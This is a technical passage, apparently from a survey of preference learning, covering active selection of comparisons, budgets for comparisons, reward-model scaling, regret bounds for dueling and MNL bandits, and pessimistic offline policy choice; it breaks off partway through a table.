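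| Difference in points | Better answer wins | z² | Slope · z² | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 4 | 0.420 | 238 |
| 4 | 98% | 16 | 0.283 | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 36 | 0.089 | 1,126 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 100 | 0.005 | 22,028 |

A criterion that omits the slope chooses the 10-point pairs, which give about 1/92 as much information as the 2-point pairs. APO does this because it maximises zᵀH⁻¹z, in which H contains only the slopes of past comparisons. With one unknown weight, zᵀH⁻¹z is z²/H, which is always largest for the 10-point pairs. A new comparison multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + slope · zᵀH⁻¹z, so the D-optimal choice maximises slope · zᵀH⁻¹z. The M-AUPO score in the previous section includes the slope.

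The slopes depend on the unknown utilities, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace them all with a lower bound. They assume that feature vectors and θ have length at most 1, so for pairs the slopes lie between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring their differences makes the design worse by at most a factor of 2.4. They tried a design that adapts to the estimated slopes and saw no benefit for pairs. With utilities between −5 and 5, the slopes can differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so the learner should first run a small pilot to estimate them.

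### When only the order matters

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a learner who wants only the order of each pair should not try to measure every gap equally well. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 with an interval extending 1.5 each way, and another has an estimated gap of 0.2 with an interval extending 0.6. The first interval is wider, but it excludes zero, so the order is already clear. Zhao and Jun therefore ask about the pair with the largest value of

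interval half-width − |estimated gap|.

The paper compares this rule with APO on d pairs that each depend on a separate weight. All the gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. APO spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs d/ε² comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. The new rule stops asking about the easy pairs and needs d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, APO needs 10,000 comparisons and the new rule needs 200 when d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

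The saving applies when the learner must order every pair correctly, which is a demanding goal. A policy that picks the wrong answer from a pair with a gap of 0.1 loses only 0.1, so half of the 200 comparisons go towards avoiding that loss. A learner who only wants a good policy could ignore pairs whose gaps are almost certainly below some tolerance.

A second algorithm in the paper has a guarantee that adapts to the gaps in the pool, and the guarantee's leading term matches a lower bound up to a constant that depends on the largest gap. But the algorithm begins with a warm-up of order κd² comparisons. With 100 features and slopes of 0.25, the paper's constants give more than 13 million warm-up comparisons, before multiplying by a further logarithmic factor. The simple greedy rule needs no warm-up and is the one Zhao and Jun tested on language-model data.

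### A budget for comparisons

An optimal design keeps zᵀV⁻¹z at or below d, so the standard error of any predicted gap in the pool is at most √(d/(n · slope)). If the confidence interval extends r standard errors each way, keeping the error within a tolerance requires

n ≈ r² · d / (slope · tolerance²).

For one difference chosen in advance, r = 2 gives about 95% confidence. To cover every possible difference at once, r² must be about d. A guarantee for a million listed differences falls in between, with r = 5.45 if we divide the 5% error probability equally among them. The table uses a slope of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.5.

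| Features | One difference | A million differences | Every difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,400 | 47,500 | 160,000 |
| 2,048 | 131,000 | 970,000 | 67 million |

Halving the tolerance multiplies these numbers by four, and a slope of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.5. At seven minutes per comparison, as in the earlier study of long answers, 6,400 comparisons take about 750 hours of rating and 67 million take 7.8 million hours.

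The formula uses the large-sample standard error and leaves out the constants in the theorems, so it gives a planning estimate, not a guarantee. It also assumes that the pool contains well-matched pairs in every direction. If, in all the pairs that can be used to estimate some weight, one option is much more likely to be chosen than the other, no design can keep the slope near 0.25.

### Real datasets and learning curves

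HH-RLHF has about 160,000 comparisons, and Tülu 3 used about a million. *MOSLIM* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback, another public dataset, has 64,967 data points with preference scores. NECTAR has 183,000 questions, each with a ranking of seven answers. By the earlier information count, these rankings carry about as much information as 1.6 million random pairs.

With 2,048 features and an optimal design, HH-RLHF is therefore large enough to estimate one chosen difference to within 0.5, and Tülu 3's data are just about large enough for a million differences. Even NECTAR is about 40 times too small for a guarantee covering every difference.

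Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give the most detailed recent learning curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied both the preferences and the true rewards. For each new prompt, the trained model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers measured how much the true reward rose.

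The highest gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds 87% as much reward as going from 600 to 6,000. For the smallest model, √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets and log n explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which is right. Growth proportional to √n or n fitted much worse, at 80% and 57%. All the datasets had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered only two prompts. The curve therefore shows the value of adding prompts and doesn't show whether more comparisons for the same prompts would help.

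Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model in which the answers' rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. A set of n comparisons involves at most 2n answers, so the policy cannot do better than finding the best of those 2n. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the expected gain is at most

s · √(2 · log(1 + 2n)).

This limit rises from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations as n goes from 600 to 300,000. Constraining the policy's KL divergence from its starting model can reduce the gain further. The mathematical model leaves out the main reason for training a reward model, which is that comparisons of some answers help predict the rewards of others. Its match with the experiment therefore suggests, but does not show, that real reward models face this limit.

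### Why fewer comparisons are often enough

The measured curve shows useful learning with far fewer comparisons than the worst-case formula gives. If we counted every parameter of the 0.6-billion-parameter model as a feature, that formula would give 38 billion comparisons for a single difference.

One reason is that most of the features vary little, or vary together. With a ridge penalty λ, the number of features in the formula can be replaced, roughly, by an effective dimension,

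sum over directions i of v_i / (v_i + λ/(n · slope)),

where v_i is the average squared feature difference in direction i. Suppose there are 2,048 directions with v_i = 1/i², λ = 1, n = 5,000 and the slope is 0.2. The effective dimension is then about 49. The ridge penalty achieves this by keeping the weights small in directions with little data. If one of those weights is in fact large, the learner will make large errors on the rare pairs that depend on it.

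*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) applies the same idea to individual users. It represents each person's reward as a weighted combination of shared base reward functions and estimates the weights from 40 answers per person. The budget formula implies that 40 well-chosen comparisons with a slope of 0.25 leave a standard error on a predicted gap of at most 0.71 with five base functions, or at most 2 with 40. Learning the base functions still takes a lot of data, and their quality kept improving with larger datasets and networks.

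Pretraining also helps, because the language model has already learned from ordinary writing to represent properties of text. It then only needs the comparisons to learn which of these properties people prefer. A learner starting from random features would also have to learn the properties themselves from the comparisons.

Developers usually want less than a guarantee for every difference. With 2,048 features, the table's 131,000 comparisons fall to about 33,000 if the target is only a root-mean-square error of 0.5. To order two answers with a gap of 2, the error can be as large as 2, which takes one sixteenth of the 131,000 comparisons, or about 8,200. The theory only partly reflects this. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong order by a quantity that falls exponentially with n, but the bound is informative only when n exceeds a constant times K⁴d²/gap².

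### Disagreement as a ceiling on accuracy

Developers often measure a reward model by its accuracy in predicting which answer a rater preferred. Even the true utilities would not score 100%, because raters sometimes choose the worse answer. For pairs whose utilities differ by 1, the highest possible accuracy is 73%. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, so the true reward would have matched only 66.4% of them. The trained models' gains still grew roughly like √(log n).

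A developer can estimate the ceiling by asking two raters about each pair. If two independent raters agree on a fraction a of the pairs, the highest possible accuracy lies between

a and [1 + √(2a − 1)]/2.

If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, a perfect reward model would match a single rater's choices on 70% to 82% of them. It would reach 82% if all pairs were equally hard, but only 70% if raters were unanimous on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A reward model with 70% accuracy could therefore be perfect or have up to 12 points left to gain.

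Noise in the test labels also makes progress look smaller than it is. If all test pairs have a utility gap of 1 and a reward model goes from ordering 80% of them correctly to 90%, its measured accuracy rises only from 63.9% to 68.5%. Using the majority choice of five raters for each test pair would raise the highest expected accuracy from 73% to 88%. For training, five answers about one pair give as much information under the logit model as one answer about each of five pairs with the same feature difference. In practice, new pairs are usually safer because they also average out pair-specific effects that the features don't capture.

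Adding raters does not correct a bias they share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learned this habit would score well when tested against the majority choice, so catching the error requires checking separately whether the answers are correct.

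### Does choosing the questions help in practice?

The largest gains appear in simulations where the learner knows the right features. Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions each from NECTAR and the Anthropic data behind HH-RLHF, reduced the text to 100 features for NECTAR and 36 for the Anthropic data, and simulated rankings from a fitted Plackett-Luce model. On NECTAR, their design needed 150 questions to match what APO, the closest competitor, reached with 500. On the Anthropic data, it needed 300 to match what its closest competitors, including random selection, reached with 1,000.

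Such a design is hard to compute when the learner may show any K out of N answers. With 100 answers and K = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, approximate the design with a method called DopeWolfe. At each step, it draws a random sample of sets, finds the one with the largest sum of zᵀV⁻¹z over its pairs, and shifts some of the comparisons to that set. For sets of three out of 100 answers, about 100 steps were enough and took under three minutes. The resulting questions gave more accurate rankings than randomly chosen questions on three question-answering datasets. They also did so with the real rankings available for two of those datasets.

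That success was in ranking answers within a fixed pool. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, where prompts arrived at random, DopeWolfe did worse than random selection. A design that suits one prompt's answers can leave out directions that matter for other prompts.

Das and colleagues tested APO with language models. On a task of writing positive film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 comparisons that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, policies trained with APO's comparisons beat those trained with random ones about 60% of the time. However, the researchers built the dialogue pool to make selection matter, raising the share of nearly tied pairs from about 43% to 56% and cutting the share of easy ones from 19% to 12.5%. They say random selection is more likely to do badly in such a pool.

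Zhao and Jun used the same Anthropic data without this adjustment. They trained a linear reward model on fixed features from the language model Gemma 2, collecting 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their greedy rule gave better predictions of held-out preferences than random selection, APO, D-optimal selection and two other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but improved slowly after that. Always selecting the pair closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight new answers, the greedy rule again did better on average, but some confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

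A neural network's uncertainty is harder to estimate than a linear model's, and a poor estimate can cancel the benefit of active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways to estimate this uncertainty and reports that active selection beat random selection when the estimate came from an ensemble of networks or from two other approximations. It did not with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network, and it only matched random selection with the paper's own method.

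In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. Other models supplied the preferences. Choosing pairs actively did not consistently improve the win rate over choosing them at random, and each round of questions and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness task, training on random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points, with very large differences between runs, while training on actively chosen pairs left the score almost unchanged.

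Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most varied, then took the pairs with the largest reward gap by the model's own estimate. Those pairs have the smallest estimated slopes, so there is a theoretical reason to expect little from the rule. The result is good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence against rules that take the slope into account.

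Before collecting many labels, a learner can check how much selection would help by computing V for a random sample of the pool, finding the largest zᵀV⁻¹z among the differences that matter, and dividing it by d. In the example with points and length, the ratio is 10/2 = 5, so random selection needs five times as many comparisons as optimal selection for the same worst-case precision. If the ratio is close to 1, random selection is nearly optimal. If it is large because of a few rare features, adding some well-matched pairs that vary those features may give most of the benefit without an adaptive algorithm.

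## Bounding regret while the learner chooses what to show

A laboratory can show its raters poor answers without harming anyone, but when a chatbot asks its users to choose between two answers, every poor answer adds to its regret because the users came for a good one. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who can find out which slot machine pays best only by putting money into them.

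In a dueling bandit, the learner shows two options in each round and sees only which one the user prefers. Most papers define the regret in a round as the best option's utility minus the average utility of the two shown. If A, B and C have utilities 1, 0 and −1, showing A with B gives a regret of 0.5, and showing B with C gives 1.5. Showing A with itself gives zero regret but no information about the utilities. Weak regret is more lenient because it counts only the better of the two options, which suits users who read both answers and keep the one they like.

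### The standard bound

The proof is easiest to follow for a particular way of choosing pairs. Let û(a) be the estimated utility of option a, and let w(a, b) be the width of the confidence set for this pair, meaning the largest disagreement about the gap u(a) − u(b) between any two parameters in the set. GINOP, an algorithm by Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, shows the pair with the largest value of

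û(a) + û(b) + w(a, b).

The first two terms favour options that look good, and the third favours pairs whose gap is uncertain. Since w(a, a) = 0, GINOP pairs its favourite with itself only when the estimated gap between the favourite and every other option is at least as large as that pair's width. In a chatbot, that would mean giving one answer and no longer asking the user to compare two.

**The true parameter is in the set.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the always-valid sets described earlier contain the true parameter in every round at once, even though earlier answers influence later questions. The rest of the proof assumes that all the sets contain it.

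**The width bounds the loss.** Suppose GINOP shows a and b while the best option is a\*. It could have shown a\* with b instead, so the pair it chose must score at least as high. Cancelling û(b) gives

û(a\*) − û(a) ≤ w(a, b) − w(a\*, b).

The estimate and the truth both lie in the set, so the true gap u(a\*) − u(a) exceeds the estimated one by at most w(a\*, a). The same two inequalities hold with a and b exchanged. Adding all four cancels every width that involves a\* and leaves

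[u(a\*) − u(a)] + [u(a\*) − u(b)] ≤ 2w(a, b).

The left side is twice the loss, so the loss in each round is at most w(a, b). The learner can lose a lot only by showing a pair it is very uncertain about, and showing such a pair reduces the uncertainty.

**The squared widths have a small sum.** With linear utilities, w(a, b) is at most 2r · √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where r is the radius of the confidence set, z is the feature difference, and V is now λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over earlier rounds. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the logarithm of the determinant can grow by at most d · log(1 + 4T/(dλ)) in T rounds. For λ ≥ 4, no zᵀV⁻¹z exceeds 1, and so

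sum of zᵀV⁻¹z over T rounds ≤ 2d · log(1 + 4T/(dλ)).

This is the elliptical potential lemma. With ten features, λ = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the sum is at most 138, or 0.014 per round on average.

**Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the sum of the widths.** The sum of T numbers is at most √(T × the sum of their squares). In the example, the sum of √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is at most √(10,000 × 138), or about 1,175. In general, the bound on this sum is of order √(dT), and multiplying it by 2r gives a bound on the regret. If r is of order √d, the regret bound is of order d√T, up to logarithms.

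The constant κ enters the regret bound through the radius r. The matrix V gives every comparison full weight, although a lopsided one provides very little information, so a confidence set measured with V needs a radius of order κ√d. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list three analyses from 2021 to 2024 that give regret of order κd√T for this reason. With utilities between −5 and 5, κ is 22,028 and the learner can lose at most 10 per round, so regret never exceeds 10T. With ten features, the bound κd√T falls below 10T only after 485 million rounds.

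### Why no learner can beat d√T

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) proves that when regret counts both options shown, any learner has worst-case regret of at least d√T/34. In the hard case, every weight in θ is either +Δ or −Δ, with Δ of order √(d/T). Each feature of an option has magnitude at most about 1/√d because the feature vector has length 1, so flipping the sign of one weight changes the gap between two options by at most 4Δ/√d. With the proof's value of Δ, the KL divergence between the two signs over all T comparisons is at most about 0.03, so the learner can do little better than guess each sign. Guessing about half of the signs wrong would give a total regret of about d√T/8, and the proof guarantees about a quarter of that.

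Regret has the same order when it counts only the better of the two options shown. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) proves a lower bound of order d√T for this weak regret too.

The hard case requires a very large set of options. For a fixed, moderate number of options per round, *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves a lower bound of only √(dT) and gives a staged algorithm that matches it in d and T. With 100 features, √(dT) is a tenth of d√T. But κ can easily cancel this improvement. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) studies a learner who shows one option and gets a yes or a no, and its bound has a main term of κ√(dT). This is smaller than d√T only if d exceeds κ², which means more than 90 features when κ is 9.5 and more than 485 million when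 κ is 22,028.

### How κ leaves the main term

The confidence sets based on self-concordance measure errors with H, the sum of slope · zzᵀ, and have a radius of order √d without κ. Repeating the last two steps of the proof with H in place of V shows that

sum of √slope · w over T rounds is at most of order d√T.

If every pair shown had a slope of 1/4, √slope would be 1/2 and the regret would be at most twice this sum. The bound is much looser only for lopsided pairs, whose slopes are close to 0. But a lopsided pair always contains a poor option, so showing it adds to the regret, and a learner with low regret can't have shown many.

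Ben Yahmed and colleagues make this precise. Let ρ be the loss in a round. The gap between the two options shown is at most 2ρ, because neither can be better than the best option. The slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and changes by at most 1/4 per unit of gap. (The true maximum is about 0.1, but 1/4 is good enough.) Therefore

1/4 ≤ slope + ρ/2, and so 1/2 ≤ √slope + √(ρ/2).

Multiplying by 2w, summing over the rounds and applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the last term gives

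regret ≤ 2 · (sum of √slope · w) + √(2 · regret · sum of w²).

The first term is of order d√T. The sum of w² is at most κ times the sum of slope · w², so it is of order κd². One of the two terms on the right must be at least half the regret. If it is the first, the regret is of order d√T, and if it is the second, solving for the regret gives order κd². Either way,

regret is at most of order d√T + κd².

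The constant κ now multiplies a term that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms.

Lee and colleagues reach the same form by splitting the rounds into two groups. Warm-up rounds are those in which the learner is still too uncertain about the utility gap between some pair of options. In every other round, all predicted gaps are within 1 of the truth, so the option that looks best has a utility within 1 of the best option's, and the slope between those two is at least 0.197. Each warm-up round increases log det H by at least order 1/(κd), and the total increase is only of order d, so there are at most about κd² warm-up rounds. The algorithm doesn't use this split, which appears only in the proof, whereas Lee and Oh's algorithm from the earlier section checks its uncertainty in every round and behaves differently during the warm-up.

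In this version, the learner shows its current favourite together with up to K − 1 other options that are informative to compare with it, and the user ranks them all. If every set has K options, weak regret is at most of order d√(T/K) + κd², ignoring powers of B. The bound improves as K grows, partly because weak regret doesn't include a penalty for the extra options.

### Rewards that are not linear

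GINOP needs only a class of possible reward functions, a best fit and a confidence set, so the functions can be neural networks. The elliptical potential lemma applies to matrices, so analyses of general function classes usually replace it with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how many times a function can agree with the truth on all earlier questions and still be badly wrong about the next one.

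Their version measures errors by squared differences, and for logit feedback it grows with κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a "locally sensitive" version that takes the slope into account. Fix a tolerance ε. A new pair is independent of the earlier pairs if some function in the class satisfies two conditions:

- Its expected loss on the earlier pairs exceeds that of the true function by at most ε² in total.
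- On the new pair, slope · (error in the gap)² is greater than ε², with the slope taken at the true gap.

The dimension D is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it. (The full definition also takes the maximum over all larger tolerances.) A wrong prediction about a lopsided pair counts for little, because the user's answer would hardly depend on it. If N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to within 1/T in loss, GINOP's regret is at most of order

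√(D · log N · T) + κ · D² · log N.

For linear utilities, D and log N are both of order d, up to logarithms. The regret bound is then d√T + κd³, which is slightly worse than using the elliptical lemma directly, where the second term is κd².

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, obtained a parallel result in the same month with a different rule, SI-CDB. It first picks the option a that is best under the fitted reward function r₁. It then picks the other option b, together with a plausible reward function r₂, to maximise

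2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

With these coefficients, the total loss from a and b is at most the error of r₁ in the gap between them plus twice the error of r₂ in the same gap, so the proof only has to control errors about pairs that the learner showed. Rounds with small errors contribute a term that grows with T but depends only polynomially on B. The number of rounds with large errors can be exponential in B but grows only logarithmically with T.

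Neither result makes neural networks easy to use, because finding the best fit or the widest disagreement over a general class can be intractable. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient versions to future work.

### Are comparisons as good as observed rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is "statistically as efficient as learning from direct reward observations". They reason that a learner who sees noisy rewards also has regret of order d√T, and that κ does not appear in the main term.

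In the long run this is right, up to a constant. A comparison can't be more informative than the two noisy utilities behind it, as the count of information in rankings showed. The 2020 paper on stochastic contextual dueling bandits uses this fact to extend a lower bound on regret from observed rewards to comparisons. With Gumbel noise, the two noisy utilities have a Fisher information of 1/2 about the gap, while the comparison's information equals the slope of the logistic function, which is 1/4 when the options are equally good. The comparison then keeps half of the information, which raises the regret by a factor of about √2.

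But a comparison with a gap of 2 keeps only 21% of the information, and one with a gap of 5 keeps only 1.3%. A new learner doesn't know which options are well matched, and the term with κ accounts for the regret this could add. The table shows how many rounds it takes for d√T to exceed that term with ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Range of utilities | κ | If the second term is κd² | If it is κd³ |
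|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 9.5 | 9,100 | 910,000 |
| −5 to 5 | 22,028 | 49 billion | 4.9 trillion |

The claim of equal efficiency therefore applies only to very long runs, unless utilities vary little. These are upper bounds, and a real learner may do much better. In Ben Yahmed and colleagues' simulations, with ten features, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear utilities. Since κ is never below 4, κd³ is at least 4,000 in these simulations, about nine times d√T, so the theorem can't explain why GINOP did so well over such a short run.

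### Choices from an offered set

In an MNL bandit, the learner offers up to K products in each round, and the customer buys one of them or nothing. Product i earns r(i), between 0 and 1, and the expected revenue from a set S is

[sum of r(i) · exp(u(i)) over S] / [v0 + sum of exp(u(i)) over S].

Regret here is lost revenue. If every product earns the same amount, maximising revenue means maximising the chance of a sale or a click.

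Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, study this problem with feature vectors and θ of length at most 1. For equal revenues, they prove that the best achievable regret is of order

[√(v0 · K)/(v0 + K)] · d√T,

with matching upper and lower bounds up to logarithms. If all utilities are zero, a customer buys something with probability K/(v0 + K), and the factor in brackets is exactly the standard deviation of whether a sale occurs.

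| v0 | K | Chance of a sale | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To see why larger sets help, suppose the learner is unsure only about how attractive its products are overall. If the chance of a sale is p, an error of one unit in this common utility changes that chance by about p(1 − p). Each customer's decision provides information p(1 − p) about the utility, so the typical error in estimating it is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The typical error in the chance of a sale is therefore proportional to the product, √(p(1 − p)). When nine customers in ten buy, the learner gets less information than when half do, but its error in the chance of a sale is still smaller because that chance is less sensitive to the utility.

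If v0 equals K, the outside option's weight grows in proportion to the size of the set, and the factor stays at 0.5. Some earlier lower bounds assumed v0 = K and others v0 = 1. According to Lee and Oh, this difference led several later papers to describe misleadingly how regret depends on K.

When revenues are unequal and v0 = 1, the best achievable regret rate is d√T for any K. In the earlier shop example, adding a product that earned 4 to one that earned 10 lowered the average revenue. Adding more products that earn 4 would lower it further, so the best set has one product even if K is 100. When revenues are equal, an extra product always raises the chance of a sale, so the learner offers K products and learns about all of them.

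Lee and Oh's algorithm, OFU-MNL+, gives each product the highest utility that the confidence set allows and offers the set of products with the largest revenue under these utilities. Raising utilities can sometimes lower a set's estimated revenue, because making a cheap product more attractive can draw customers away from expensive ones. But raising the utilities of products in the best set can't push its estimated revenue below the true value, because each of these products earns at least as much as the set's average revenue per customer. If one earned less, dropping it would improve the set.

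In simulations with 100 products and five features, the regret of OFU-MNL+ and two older algorithms tended to fall as K rose from 5 to 15 when revenues were equal, but showed no such trend when revenues were random.

Maximising revenue is also different from maximising the customer's utility. Under the Gumbel model, the expected utility of the option a customer picks, including its noise, is log(v0 + sum of exp(u(i))) plus a constant, which rises whenever the shop adds a product. In the shop example, offering both products instead of only the more profitable one raises the customer's expected utility by 0.24 but lowers the shop's revenue by 0.70. A low-regret algorithm would learn to withhold the less profitable product. A developer who wants to please users should therefore check what r(i) stands for before adopting an MNL bandit. Even with every r(i) equal to 1, the algorithm maximises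 the chance that people choose something rather than how much they like it.

### Bounds that depend on the variance

The standard deviation in the table isn't a coincidence. If the learner's error about the utility of product i is e(i), the error in the set's expected revenue is, to first order,

sum of p(i) · [r(i) − average revenue] · e(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the customer chooses i. This is the covariance between the revenue from a customer's choice and the learner's error about the chosen option. The outside option counts as a choice with zero revenue and zero error. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the elliptical potential lemma controls the one for the error.

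Lee and Oh used this idea in their 2025 paper to prove regret of order

d · √(σ₁² + … + σ_T²)

for long runs, where σ_t² is the variance of the revenue from the set offered in round t. With equal revenues and v0 = 1, the variance is of order 1/K, which recovers the rate d√(T/K). With unequal revenues, the revenue can still vary a great deal when almost everyone buys, because customers buy different things. Since σ_t² is at most 1, the bound is never worse than d√T in order.

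The lower-order term is again large. Under Lee and Oh's condition, the version with constant computation per round reaches this rate only when T exceeds e^{B²} plus κ²B⁸d², up to logarithms. With B = 5, five products per set and two features, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. They ran simulations of this size for 3,000 rounds. The constant-time algorithm accumulated a lot of regret during its warm-up and then had the flattest regret curve. Their other algorithm, which refits the model by maximum likelihood in every round, performed best early on and kept its advantage as B grew. It is the better choice for a short run if enough computation is available.

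Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, study a different problem that also goes by the name of MNL bandit. The learner takes one action, such as recommending a product, and one of K outcomes follows. The customer may buy it, add it to a wish list, ask not to see it again, and so on. Each outcome has a known reward and its own vector of d weights. With a finite set of actions, Boudart and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order

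s · d√(KT),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the best action. (They write s as R/√κ\*, with R the length of the reward vector.) The upper bound also has a lower-order term of κd²K². Here regret grows with K because each additional outcome brings d more weights to estimate. In Lee and Oh's problem, all the products share one θ.

Both results extend work on yes-or-no feedback about a single option. Boudart and colleagues trace the regret bound for that setting from κd√T in 2010 to d√T + κd² in 2020, and then to s · d√T + κd² in 2021. If the best advertisement gets a click 98% of the time, s is 0.14. Dueling bandits can't benefit from a small s, because the best pair is the best option shown twice, where the slope is always 1/4, and because the learner's loss is measured in utility, which doesn't flatten out as a probability does near 1.

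### Utilities that change over time

All these bounds assume that θ stays fixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, let the utilities change arbitrarily between −1 and 1 from round to round. They measure regret against the best single option in hindsight. One of their applications is a service that sends each of a user's queries to one of several language models and asks the user to rank sample answers.

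If people rank the options by their current utilities and the noise scale s is at most 0.1, every algorithm has regret proportional to T in the worst case. This is true even if there are only two options and the learner sees them ranked in every round. The proof constructs two sequences of utilities that produce the same rankings but require different choices from the learner.

In one such pair of sequences, option Y always has utility 0. In the first sequence, option X has utility 1 in a random 49.7% of rounds and −0.5 in the rest. In the second, X has utility −1 in a random 49.7% of rounds and 0.5 in the rest. With s = 0.1, X ranks first exactly half the time in both sequences, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But the average utility of X is 0.245 in the first and −0.245 in the second, so any learner loses at least 0.12 per round on average in one of the two cases. The learner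 can infer from the rankings how often X is better, but almost nothing about how much better it is. With ten times as much noise, the sigmoid is nearly straight over this range, and the same construction makes the learner lose only 0.01 per round.

Slow change makes learning possible. Let P be the total change in the utilities, added up over all rounds. Liu and colleagues estimate the current utilities from the last m rankings by converting the frequency with which one option beats another into a utility gap. The noise contributes an error of order 1/√m per round, and the changes within the window contribute order mP in total. The best window balances the two and adds

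P^{1/3} · T^{2/3}

to the regret of whichever standard algorithm then uses the estimates. If the learner sees rankings only of the options it proposes, and every proposed option counts, the extra term is P^{1/5} · T^{4/5}. Either way, regret per round goes to zero if P grows more slowly than T. With a million rounds and P = 1,000, the best window is about 100 rankings, and the extra regret per round is about 0.1 with full rankings and 0.25 with partial ones, ignoring constants.

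Those constants matter because the error bound for the estimates contains the factor s · (e^{1/s} + 1)², which is about 14 for s = 1 but about 49 million for s = 0.1. The factor goes to infinity as s approaches zero, because people who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the options.

A long-term user may instead rank the options by their average utility so far. This average changes by at most 2/t in round t, however much the utilities change, so the learner can track it. If the noise scale is a fixed constant and the user ranks every option in every round, regret per round goes to zero with no condition on P. The best tuning of the standard algorithm gives total regret of order T^{5/6}, up to logarithms. If the user ranks only the proposed options, using each option's average utility over the rounds in which the learner proposed it, the theorem requires P to grow more slowly than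 T^{1/3}.

The learner also fails here when there is too little noise. With rankings of every option, regret is nearly proportional to T if s is below order 1/(T log T). With rankings of proposed options only, s is already too small if it is below order 1/log T. In that second case, an option that did badly early on keeps ranking last while its utility recovers, and the learner can't tell that the option is catching up without continuing to propose it.

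## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

A learner who cannot ask any more questions has to choose a policy using only the comparisons already collected. The greedy policy picks the option with the highest fitted utility. It can do badly even when the fitted utilities predict the data well, because the learner has often overestimated the top option's utility. Options with few comparisons have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to rank first by luck.

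### One lucky comparison

Answers A, B and C again have utilities 1, 0 and −1. A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons. Raters compared C only once, with B, and C won, which happens 27% of the time. Maximum likelihood gives C no finite utility, so the learner adds a ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 on each answer's gap to B. The fit then puts A 0.99 above B and C 1.63 above B. The greedy policy picks C and loses 2 units of utility compared with choosing A, although the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps over the 101 comparisons is only 0.26.

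Such accidents become nearly certain as the number of options grows. If ten answers were as bad as C and raters compared each of them with B once, the chance that at least one would beat B is 96%.

A stronger penalty would help here. With λ = 1, the fitted gaps to B are 0.95 for A and 0.40 for C, so the learner picks A. But the result then depends on the learner's choice of λ.

A pessimistic learner relies on the data instead, scoring each option at the lowest utility in its confidence interval. The 95% interval for A's gap to B starts at 0.55, while the interval for C, which is based on a single win, starts at −3.66. The learner therefore picks A.

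### When more data does not help

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the greedy policy fails however many comparisons the learner has. The case has one prompt with four options, and the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, where the third weight only makes the weights sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between options 1 and 2, and one is between options 2 and 3.

| Option | Features | True utility | Fitted utility if option 2 beats option 3 |
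|---|---|---|---|
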